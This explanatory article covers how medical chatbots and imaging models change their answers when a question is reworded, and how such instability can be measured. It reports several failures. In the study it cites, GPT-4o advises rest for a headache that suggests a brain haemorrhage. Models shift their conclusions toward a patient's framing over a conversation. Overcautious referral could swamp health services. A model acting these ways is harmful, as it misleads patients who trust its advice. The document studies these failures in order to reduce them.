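# How a clinical AI should respond when rephrasing a question changes its answer

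## When a reworded medical question gets a different answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give a different answer to a medical question when it is reworded. An answer that depends on the wording is called unstable, and a change of answer between two wordings of one question is called a flip. Strictly, a rewording is a version of the question that a competent clinician would always answer the same way, so when a model contradicts itself across two rewordings, at least one of its answers is wrong. Patients encounter this problem when they describe symptoms to a chatbot, and clinicians encounter it when they consult a model about a case or a scan. Research on the subject covers how to detect unstable answers and what a system should do when it finds one.

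In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to decide what to do as if they were at home with the symptoms. Three of the four groups consulted a language model. Two participants using OpenAI's GPT-4o received the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a stroke involving bleeding into the space between the brain and the tissues that cover it. Both told the model about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light.

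The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces two exchanges in which users described a headache to GPT-4o. The first user called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised painkillers and rest in a dark, quiet room. The second user had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room or calling emergency services, naming meningitis and brain haemorrhage as possible causes. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* (2026) points out that the advice to the first user could have killed a real patient.

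The two messages are not quite rewordings, because only the second user mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. An emergency doctor writing in Inside Medicine says that almost every headache patient in an emergency room will be asked whether this is the worst headache of their life and whether it began suddenly. The second user had already answered yes to both, so GPT-4o had some reason to take that message more seriously. It had much less reason to treat the first as minor, because headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is the textbook picture of meningitis. A clinician who heard those symptoms would want the patient seen urgently, or would at least ask how the headache began. The advice on what to do next should be the same for both messages, even though the likely diagnoses may differ.

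Bean and colleagues call this an extreme case, so it doesn't show how often reworded questions get different answers. It also includes only one reply to each message, so GPT-4o might have told the first user to go to hospital if it had been sent the same message again.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, using the whole text so far: the user's message and whatever the model has already written. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, give it as

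$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

where z_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers often restrict the draw to the likeliest candidates; Shyr and colleagues kept the top 30 and set the temperature at 0.5.

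Suppose a reply has begun "You should" and only two continuations are in play, "rest" and "go" (to hospital). After one wording of the question their scores are 2.0 and 1.0. Another wording leaves "rest" at 2.0 and lifts "go" to 2.5. These scores are invented, but the arithmetic is the real one:

| Temperature | First wording: "rest" / "go" | Second wording: "rest" / "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% / 27% | 38% / 62% |
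| 0.5 | 88% / 12% | 27% / 73% |
| Close to 0 | nearly 100% / 0% | nearly 0% / 100% |

Sampling noise is the variation within one cell of this table, where asking the question again in the same words may produce a different answer. Dependence on wording is the difference between the two columns. Lowering the temperature reduces the noise and, in this example, widens the difference between the columns until each wording gets its own answer every time. A developer who lowers the temperature and sees the same reply on every run therefore still doesn't know whether rewording the question would change it.

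A small difference at one position can also grow. Every later score depends on the earlier words, so once the reply includes "migraine", the sentences that follow will mostly be about managing a migraine. It is harder to say why "terrible headache" led there and "worst headache ever" did not. A plausible guess is that "worst headache ever", together with "suddenly", appears in medical writing near brain haemorrhage, while people use "terrible headache" for all sorts of headaches. Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the Bean study, told Science News that the reason is unknown.

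### Separating noise from wording

Shyr and colleagues take two terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement between measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. They measured repeatability by running each case 100 times per prompt, and reproducibility by changing the instructions on how to reason about the case. Changing the patient's words is different, but the same logic applies. Any test of rewording also needs to count how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same.

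In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared how often models' answers to patients' questions agree when the same question is repeated and when it is reworded to lean towards the opposite answer. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, abstracts of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in opposite framings, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" Another model judged what each reply concluded from the evidence. On average, two replies to the same positively framed question agreed 76.2% of the time, and replies to opposite framings agreed 72.0% of the time.

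Replies to opposite framings disagreed in 28% of pairs, but replies also disagreed in nearly 24% of pairs when the wording did not change, perhaps partly because the judging model made errors. The framing therefore added about four percentage points, though without that comparison it would have seemed responsible for all 28. This average effect is modest but far too consistent to be chance, and it appeared even though the models had the same evidence both times.

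A little indirect evidence suggests that the headache case was not pure chance. Bean and colleagues also replaced their human participants with a simulated patient, itself a language model, and ran ten conversations for each of the 30 pairings of model and scenario. In 26 pairings, the simulated patient chose the right course of action either every time or never. Real people's results varied much more. Some of this variation must come from people leaving things out, since 16 of the 30 human conversations the researchers read closely began with only part of the relevant information. Still, what people typed seems to have affected the outcome much more than repeated sampling alone did.

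### People and wording

An answer that changes when only the wording of the question changes violates a standard that decision theorists call invariance, which is that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) considered invariance so basic that most theories assume it without stating it, and they showed that people violate it.

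Tversky and Kahneman take their medical example from *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. In that study, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read survival figures: of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five; of 100 having radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Others read the same figures as deaths, with 10 people dying during surgery or its aftermath and none during radiation. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% chose radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients.

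Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students and found a larger effect: 81.3% chose surgery on the survival figures and 20.0% on the mortality figures. The framing also swayed medical students. The mortality version gave deaths as running totals (10, then 32, then 66), but several students added them up, got 108 deaths among 100 patients, and chose radiation in some confusion. When Macchi and Zulato gave the deaths for each period separately, as 10, 22 and 34, the framing effect disappeared. Readers can understand logically equivalent texts differently, which is one reason why deciding what counts as a rewording takes some care.

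Language models show similar tendencies. *CogBias* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found framing effects in models comparable to those in people, and sometimes stronger ones in models trained to follow instructions. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested models on clinical vignettes built around ten cognitive biases and concluded that the models are prone to human-like bias. The phrasing of a model's answer can also sway the clinician who reviews it, so that review is a weaker safeguard than one might hope.

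### Why the person asking cannot see it

A chatbot user who sends one message and reads one reply can't see that different wording would have brought different advice, whereas a patient who hears different opinions from two doctors knows that the question is open. The first headache patient could have found out only by thinking to send the second patient's message. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, observes that fluent prose can make the problem worse by making a difficult case seem settled. One of Bean and colleagues' participants, asked to justify a decision, said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

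ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News. If only one in a thousand answers depended on incidental wording, that would be 40,000 answers a day.

OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o in the study. It told reporters that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, which the first headache patient needed. But the sensitivity to wording has persisted. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, published in August 2026, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude identical clinical facts about unruptured brain aneurysms and got meaningfully different advice depending on who seemed to be asking and their emotional tone. *FramingQA* (2026), a set of test questions from medicine, law, finance and robotics, also builds on the finding that models remain highly susceptible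 to how a user frames a question.

The system is in a better position than its user to check whether rewording a question changes the answer, because it can put the question to the model in several wordings and compare the results before it replies.

### Judging an answer before giving it

The simplest comparison is self-consistency, which draws several answers from one model and uses their agreement to pick an answer or gauge confidence. If seven of ten answers to the headache question recommend the emergency department, two a GP and one rest, the system picks the emergency department and may treat 70% as its confidence. But ten draws from a single wording capture only sampling noise. At a temperature close to 0, all ten answers to the first wording in the table above would be "rest".

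A model's stated confidence can be trusted if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and about 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same, but it would change the calibration. A model that gives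 every answer a score of 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUROC is 0.5.

A system can use such scores to decide which questions to answer. The share it answers is called coverage. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 questions right. If it withholds the 30 answers with the lowest scores and gets 63 of the remaining 70 right, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and coverage falls from 100% to 70%. Of the 30 withheld answers, 13 were wrong and 17 were right.

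### The possible responses

A system that finds its answer changing with the wording has several courses open to it:

- Answer anyway: give whatever answer the user's own wording produced.
- Check further: try more wordings, or look the matter up in a guideline, before replying.
- Ask: request the fact that would settle it, such as whether the headache began suddenly.
- Hedge: give an answer together with a statement of doubt.
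- Report the instability: tell the user that other wordings of the question led to a different answer, and to which one.
- Withhold: decline to give an answer.
- Refer: direct the user to a person who can examine them, and say how soon.

Several of these can be combined, but each has a drawback. Referral can be overused, and Bean and colleagues warn that overcautious chatbots could swamp health services with needless visits. Hedging is easy but may help the patient very little. GPT-4o ended its reply to the first headache patient by advising them to consult a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. That advice would suit almost any complaint, and it gave a patient with a possible brain haemorrhage a reason to wait.

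## Which rewordings should leave the answer unchanged, and how often they do not

Two wordings ask the same thing when each implies the other. For a yes-or-no question, this means both have the same right answer for every possible patient. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a large set of test questions about chest X-rays, includes a rewording only if it would have the same answer as the original on every possible X-ray.

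The easiest way to apply this test is to look for a patient for whom the two wordings have different correct answers. If there is even one, the pair fails, however similar the wordings look.

| First wording | Second wording | A patient who separates them | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pneumothorax? | Is there a collapsed lung? | None, in the everyday sense of "collapsed lung" | Yes |
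| Is there cardiomegaly? | Is the heart enlarged? | None | Yes |
| Is there a pleural effusion? | Is a pleural effusion absent? | Every patient | No |
| Is there a large pleural effusion? | Is there a pleural effusion? | Anyone with a small effusion | No |
| Is there a mass? | Could this be a nodule? | Someone with a clear 5 cm mass | Doubtful |

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. A model is consistent if it gives opposite answers when asked whether an effusion is present and whether it is absent, although a program that compared only the first word of each reply would record a flip. If a model says there is a large effusion, it should also say there is an effusion, but the reverse does not hold.

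The last pair is harder to judge because, strictly, the two questions mean different things. Radiologists usually call a rounded spot in the lung a nodule if it is up to 3 cm across and a mass if it is larger. "Could this be" also asks about a possibility, whereas "is there" asks about a fact. But someone who asks either question about a vague shadow probably wants to know whether it needs another scan, and that answer is the same for both. Sadanandan and Behzadan accept that an ambiguous shadow may justify different answers to the two questions.

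Even the first pair is ambiguous. "Collapsed lung" is the common name for a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, but doctors also use "lung collapse" to mean atelectasis, in which part of the lung has deflated. Sadanandan and Behzadan's published examples replace "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung" in one question and "atelectasis" with "lung collapse" in another. A model's errors on such wording may therefore be partly due to the ambiguity.

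### When the answer should change

A new symptom is the clearest reason for a different answer, as when a patient adds that a headache came on suddenly.

"I've had a cough for a week" and "I've had a cough for a week and I'm terrified it's cancer" describe the same cough. Both should get the same advice on whether to see a doctor, but a good reply to the second would also address the fear. When a rewording adds a worry, a fair comparison therefore looks at the clinical decision and lets the rest of the reply vary. Questions about anxiety are an exception, because the fear is itself a symptom and can affect the decision.

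A question that contains a false assumption also calls for a different reply, even though the medical facts are the same. The correct answer to "Will an antibiotic cure my cold?" is no, but a model asked "Which antibiotic will cure my cold?" should explain that none will, and it has failed if it only names one. Zhu and colleagues (2025), whom Yun and colleagues cite, found that leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time.

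### Checking that a rewording is one

Studies of rewording need thousands of examples, so researchers usually have one language model write them and other models check them. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues used the most careful procedure of the studies covered here. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways, for instance by expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with lay ones or reordering the sentence. They told it not to change any clinical facts.

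Three programs trained to judge whether one text implies another then scored every pair in both directions. A pair passed if at least two of the programs gave implication a probability of 0.85 or more in each direction and contradiction a low probability. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed. Two language models and a clinician reviewed these against a checklist covering the diagnosis, medication, symptoms, recorded findings and overall context, including severity, timing, side of the body, numbers, negations and degree of certainty. The clinician ultimately judged that 1,761 preserved the meaning.

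About one in nine rewordings (224) failed the automatic check despite GPT-4o-mini's instructions. Some of these may have been good, since the clinician reviewed only the rewordings that passed. Only one clinician did the review, and another might have judged some of them differently.

An easier check is to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how close the two lists are. Alkaeed and colleagues warn that this can give a high similarity score to "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain", which have opposite meanings despite their nearly identical wording.

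A study that skips these checks may count a changed answer as an error when the question itself has changed. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) includes an example that seems to have this problem. The original exam question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini wrote three rewordings and answered each one. Its answer changed for the rewording whose printed extract replaces the jaw and palate with "distinct facial features". Its answer stayed the same for the other two, whose extracts mention the cleft palate. The study counts the change as instability, but a clinician might also have answered differently without those two specific findings.

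### Chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. About four-fifths ask whether a particular finding is present. GPT-4 wrote five or six rewordings of each question, and GPT-5-mini used a ten-category rubric to judge whether each rewording and the original question implied each other. This left 92,856 rewordings, about 3.5 per question.

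Claude Haiku 4.5 independently judged 500 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 (91.6%). But two models can make the same mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that formal human review would make the set more trustworthy. GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation, an obvious way to change a question's meaning. Yet an appendix lists 16,714 "negation pattern" rewordings among those that were kept, far too many for that rejection rate. The label may also cover milder changes, such as "Is there any sign of X?"

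The main results give the percentage of question–rewording pairs for which the model's answer flipped. The models ran at temperature 0 or an equivalent setting, so sampling noise should have little effect.

| Model | US X-rays | Spanish X-rays | Vietnamese X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9 | – | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
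| CheXOne | 13.3 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| RadFM | 36.8 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini (500 hardest questions) | 19.3 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (500 hardest questions) | 22.8 | – | – |

The first six models are built for medical use. A version of MedGemma-4B that the researchers fine-tuned had the lowest rate in the study, 3.3%. A low rate is not always a good sign, because a model that makes little use of the image can also give consistent answers.

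The last two rows are not comparable with the others. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are general-purpose models, answered only the 500 questions on which the most models had flipped. Their rates on the full set would probably be lower, but it is hard to guess by how much, because different models mostly flip on different questions. The average correlation between two models' flips was only 0.07.

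The choice of denominator also matters. Sadanandan and Behzadan define a flip by question, so that a question counts if any of its rewordings changes the answer, but their main table counts by pair. An appendix gives both kinds of figure for MedGemma-4B on the US X-rays. There the answer flipped on 4.8% of pairs, but on 12.4% of questions with three rewordings, 15.1% of those with four and 18.2% of those with five. More rewordings mean more chances to flip. If each of k rewordings had an independent 4.8% chance, the expected share of questions would be

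$$1-(1-0.048)^k$$

which is 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8% for three, four and five rewordings. The observed rates are somewhat lower, which suggests that flips cluster on certain questions.

The denominator does not explain all the differences within the paper. Another appendix table gives flip rates of 15.6% on the US X-rays and 42.4% on the Spanish ones for MedGemma-4B, and 8.1% and 9.9% for the larger MedGemma-27B. Counting by question should raise a model's rate, yet MedGemma-27B's rates are lower than in the main table. The larger model is also steadier than the smaller one here, while the main table shows the reverse. The two tables probably come from different versions of the question set. The paper is good evidence that flips are common and that models differ widely, but weak evidence about which of these two models is better.

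How often answers changed depended heavily on the kind of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart", flipped 6 to 8% of answers. Restructuring the sentence flipped 10 to 15%. Changing how the question asks about presence, for example by asking whether the X-ray shows any sign of a finding instead of whether the finding is there, flipped the most, at 25 to 35%.

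Some of those last flips may be defensible, because a radiologist looking at a faint blur might agree that there is a sign of fluid without being ready to say that there is fluid. But that would make "evidence of" and "sign of" questions more likely to get a yes, and MedGemma-4B tended to do the opposite. Sadanandan and Behzadan examined 158 of its clearest flips and found that it tended to answer yes to casual questions and no to formal ones. It answered yes to "Can you see cardiomegaly?" and no to "Is there evidence of an enlarged cardiac silhouette?" about the same X-ray, though the formality of a question should not change whether a radiologist sees an enlarged heart.

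### Opposite framings of the same evidence

A safe treatment gets a yes to "Is X safe for Y?" and a no to "Is X dangerous for Y?" But a clinician who had read the trials should reach the same conclusion about the treatment whichever question the patient asked. Yun and colleagues therefore compared the conclusions instead of the yes-or-no answers. The judging model decided whether each reply meant that the medical outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or uncertain.

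Researchers made 6,614 pairs of questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials. In some pairs, one question asks whether a treatment works and the other asks whether it doesn't. Other pairs ask whether the treatment is worth the money, or whether to believe a friend who said it worked or didn't.

Overall, answers agreed 76.2% of the time when the wording was repeated and 72.0% of the time when the framings were opposite, a drop of about a fifth in the odds of agreement. All eight models showed some drop, and it was largest for questions about how effective a treatment is.

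The size of the gap is harder to interpret. An average gap of four points could mean that framing slightly shifts the answer to every question, or that it has no effect on most answers but determines a few. The second would be worse for the patients who asked those few questions. Not every disagreement is a contradiction, either, because "the same" and "uncertain" count as different conclusions.

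The comparison also lacked a baseline of two negative questions, as both questions in each baseline pair were positive. "How ineffective is X for Y?" is an odd question, and if odd questions get more varied answers, some of the four points would reflect that rather than a lean towards the patient's view.

The experiment may understate the problem in ordinary use because Yun and colleagues chose the evidence in advance. A chatbot that searches for evidence using the patient's words might find different documents for "safe" and "dangerous", and a chatbot that doesn't search has no trial results to limit the effect of the wording.

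Longer conversations widened the gap in agreement between opposite framings and repeated ones. Yun and colleagues wrote a script of four messages in which the patient asks about a treatment, reports a friend's experience and online testimonials, presses for confirmation that the treatment is safe (or dangerous), and announces a decision. Agreement was 70.7% between conversations with opposite framings and 78.4% when the positive conversation was repeated. For single questions, the figures were 72.4% and 75.4%. The gap therefore grew from 3 points to almost 8, partly because answers became slightly more consistent when the framing stayed the same. It generally grew as the conversation went on, except with GPT-5.1 and one of the medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1 8B.

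These conversations change more than the wording. A friend's story is new information, although it should carry little weight against several trials. In the last message, the patient thanks the model for its advice and says they will go ahead "as you recommended", whatever the model recommended, so the premise may be false. A good reply might have to correct it in one conversation and not in the other, but its account of the trials should be the same in both.

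Plain language made no detectable difference. Answers to opposite framings agreed 71.9% of the time in plain language (baseline 75.5%) and 71.5% in technical language (baseline 76.1%). This is reassuring, but the test covered only two types of question, and every model was given the same technical abstracts in both versions.

Some of the plain versions would also fail the sameness test. In one, "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". Carcinosarcoma is a rare and aggressive womb cancer, and treatments that work for it may not work for other womb cancers. This matters little here because Yun and colleagues compared framings within each style, but a study that compared the plain answer with the technical one would have to discard the pair.

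### Tone, typing errors and gender

Extra spaces, capital letters and typing errors don't change the clinical facts, so they meet the sameness test more clearly than most synonyms do. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) measured how much such changes affect advice. They used 61 synthetic cancer cases, each pairing a patient summary written by GPT-4 with a patient's question, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model, Palmyra-Med.

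Another model recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. The researchers also repeated the original questions and subtracted the changes caused by sampling noise. The table gives the remaining change, in percentage points, for six of their nine alterations.

| Alteration | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
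|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Only the 0.3 figure is too small to distinguish from chance. The changes also tended to reduce the level of care recommended. Judged against clinicians' answers, wrong advice to manage at home rose by about 4 percentage points on average. Women fared worse on some measures. For example, after the researchers added extra spaces, errors were about 7% more common for female patients than for male patients.

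The rows for spaces and capitals are the most convincing, because simple text rules made those changes and could not have altered the meaning. Llama-3-8B rewrote the tone and gender, which leaves more room for doubt. Colourful language can make pain sound worse, and a doctor might reasonably respond to that. Gender can matter even when the condition affects both sexes. In one sample post, a 55-year-old woman asks at what point her heart flutters would call for medicine to prevent strokes. A stroke-risk score that many doctors have used for this decision adds a point for being female.

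*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, addressed this doubt by having ten physicians answer the original and altered versions of 671 cases. Three physicians answered each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. This test is close to the definition of a rewording, since it checks whether clinicians give the same answer to both texts.

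The researchers then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. All five models still became less accurate when the gender or tone changed. The average loss was 1.3 percentage points for MedGemma-27B, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Individual physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison favors physicians because the researchers had selected cases on which they were stable. The researchers also point out that two texts can lead to the same broad recommendation and still differ in some clinical detail.

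A good score on the original questions isn't enough to show that a model can handle rewording. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original questions, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but lost about 10 points when the patient's language became colourful. That drop covers all cases, including those where the physicians changed their minds.

The two studies differ on the direction of the errors. In the 2025 study, the altered messages led to too little care. In the 2026 study, most models recommended too much care even before the changes, and often more after them. The models and many of the cases were different, so neither direction looks like a general rule. A developer can't correct for wording by making a model uniformly more cautious or less so.

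### Changed answers, unchanged accuracy

Many of a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. After a rewording, 8 right answers become wrong, 8 wrong ones become right and 4 wrong ones change to a different wrong option. The model still scores 70%, although 20 of its answers have changed.

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave four models, one of them text-only, multiple-choice questions about slides of tumour tissue. Rewording changed the answer on 8 to 23% of questions, depending on the model, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. When the researchers also changed the sentence introducing the question or added a line giving the model a persona, the answer changed on 25% of questions. SlideChat, a pathology model and the most stable of the four, changed a quarter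 of its answers when only the introductory sentence varied.

A hospital that compared only accuracy before and after rewording would have found nothing wrong. But patients get individual answers, and Zhang and colleagues consider this much instability disqualifying for clinical use. Their questions were all multiple-choice, so the rates might differ for free-text replies.

Mammography models have a similar weakness. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four models about breast density and about the BI-RADS category, which guides whether a woman needs further tests. In one test they replaced specialist terms in the question with neutral ones, such as "mammogram" with "image", and in another they shuffled the answer options and added fillers. They report that answers flipped with the question's format, which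 accuracy alone would not have revealed. But accuracy was also poor. On BI-RADS, no model did better than always choosing the most common category, so these answers were based on little medical knowledge that could have kept them consistent.

Medical training does not reliably solve the problem. Alkaeed and colleagues compared 16 open models, some general and some medical, on their checked rewordings. Some of the medical models were among the most stable, but others were no better than general models of similar size. The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found the same pattern. Accuracy changed modestly, but mismatch rates reached more than 23%.

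### Newer models and different askers

Most of these counts come from small or older models. The closest evidence on newer general-purpose models is *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026), an audit that changed who was asking as well as the wording. The researchers wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative and a person describing themselves. They kept the symptoms, duration and severity as similar as they could. The 41 models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and each answered every prompt three times.

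The researchers looked at lisdexamfetamine, the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models named the drug in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% of replies to caregivers and 18% of replies to patients. Sampling noise can't explain this gap, because 25 of the 41 models recommended the drug to the clinician all three times and never to the patient.

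It is less clear whether this is a fault. The three versions are not strict rewordings, because the clinician's message is written like a medical chart and names the diagnosis, while the patient's is informal and contains misspellings. A doctor would also speak differently to a colleague than to a patient, and might leave the choice of drug to the prescriber. Flathers and colleagues deliberately set no right answers.

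Still, when asked whether it would recommend any medications, the model mentioned lisdexamfetamine in 91% of replies to clinicians and 79% of replies to patients. A patient who didn't think to ask about medication would usually not learn that an approved drug existed.

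## Measuring whether an answer depends on its wording

Studies of rewording count how often the answer changes across hundreds or thousands of questions, often with an answer key. A system about to reply to a patient has only one question and no answer key, but it can still compare the model's answers to different wordings of that question.

### A check to run before replying

1. Write several rewordings of the user's question, and keep the user's own wording in the set.
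2. Discard any rewording that changes the meaning, by testing whether it and the original imply each other.
3. Put each wording to the model several times, always in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
4. Group the answers by meaning.
5. Compute how widely the answers spread over the groups, and how much of that spread comes from the wording.

Suppose a clinician uploads a chest X-ray and asks whether there is a pleural effusion. The system writes five rewordings, three pass the second step, and the model answers each of the four wordings five times:

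| Wording | "Yes" answers out of five |
|---|---|
| Is there a pleural effusion? | 1 |
| Does the radiograph demonstrate a pleural effusion? | 1 |
| Is there fluid around the lung? | 5 |
| Can you see fluid around the lung? | 5 |

The counts are invented, but they follow the pattern Sadanandan and Behzadan found in MedGemma-4B, which tended to answer yes to casual questions and no to formal ones. Without the check, the AI would probably have answered no to this clinician and yes to a colleague who asked in plainer words.

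For a second X-ray, the model answers yes three times out of five with every wording. Both X-rays have 12 yes answers out of 20, or 60%. A system that used only this pooled share would treat them alike, even though the wording strongly affects the answers for the first X-ray and has no effect for the second.

### Semantic entropy

Yes-or-no answers are easy to group, but free-text answers can differ in every word and mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped answers by meaning and measured the spread across groups. They wanted to catch wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly named the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes named G12D instead.

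They drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. GPT-3.5 then compared each new answer with one member of each existing group. If the two answers implied each other in the context of the question, the new one joined that group, and otherwise it started its own. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log_2 P(c \mid x)$$

Here x is the question, c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer falls in that group. The main version of the method estimates P(c | x) from the probabilities of the sampled answers. Many commercial models don't provide those probabilities, so a simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group. It performed about as well. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits.

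If seven of ten answers about a headache recommend the emergency department, two a GP and one rest, the semantic entropy is

$$0.7 \times 0.515 + 0.2 \times 2.322 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy of the ten answers would be zero if they all agreed and 1.58 bits if they were spread evenly over the three options. For a yes-or-no question, the maximum is 1 bit.

The result depends on how the answers are grouped. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the year of an event and others the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. The same problem arises with medical advice, because "see a doctor today" implies "see a doctor" but not the reverse. The word "today" is vital for a severe headache but may be unimportant for a wart. A developer can avoid some of these errors by deciding in advance which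 differences matter and grouping answers by the action they recommend.

Long replies are harder to compare because two of them may give the same diagnosis but different doses. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. A claim got a high uncertainty score if those answers differed in meaning.

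All these answers came from repeating one wording, so semantic entropy in its original form measures only sampling noise. It would be zero for "Can you see fluid around the lung?" in the first X-ray example.

### Separating the wording from the noise

To separate the two, the system computes the entropy twice: once for all the answers pooled together, and once for each wording alone. If it answers k wordings equally often, then

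$$H(\text{pooled}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(\text{wording } i) + B$$

The average on the right is the entropy within a wording, which comes from sampling noise. B is the part between wordings. It measures how much, on average, knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer. B is zero only if every wording gives the same mix of answers.

| | First X-ray | Second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
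| Share of "yes" for each wording | 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Pooled share of "yes" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total entropy | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Average entropy within a wording | 0.361 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Entropy between wordings | 0.610 bits | 0 bits |

For the first X-ray, a share of 1 has no entropy and a share of 0.2 has 0.722 bits, so the average within a wording is (0 + 0 + 0.722 + 0.722) / 4 = 0.361. Subtracting this from the pooled entropy of 0.971 leaves 0.610, so about 63% of the spread comes from the wording. For the second X-ray, each wording has the same entropy as the pool, so none of the spread comes from the wording.

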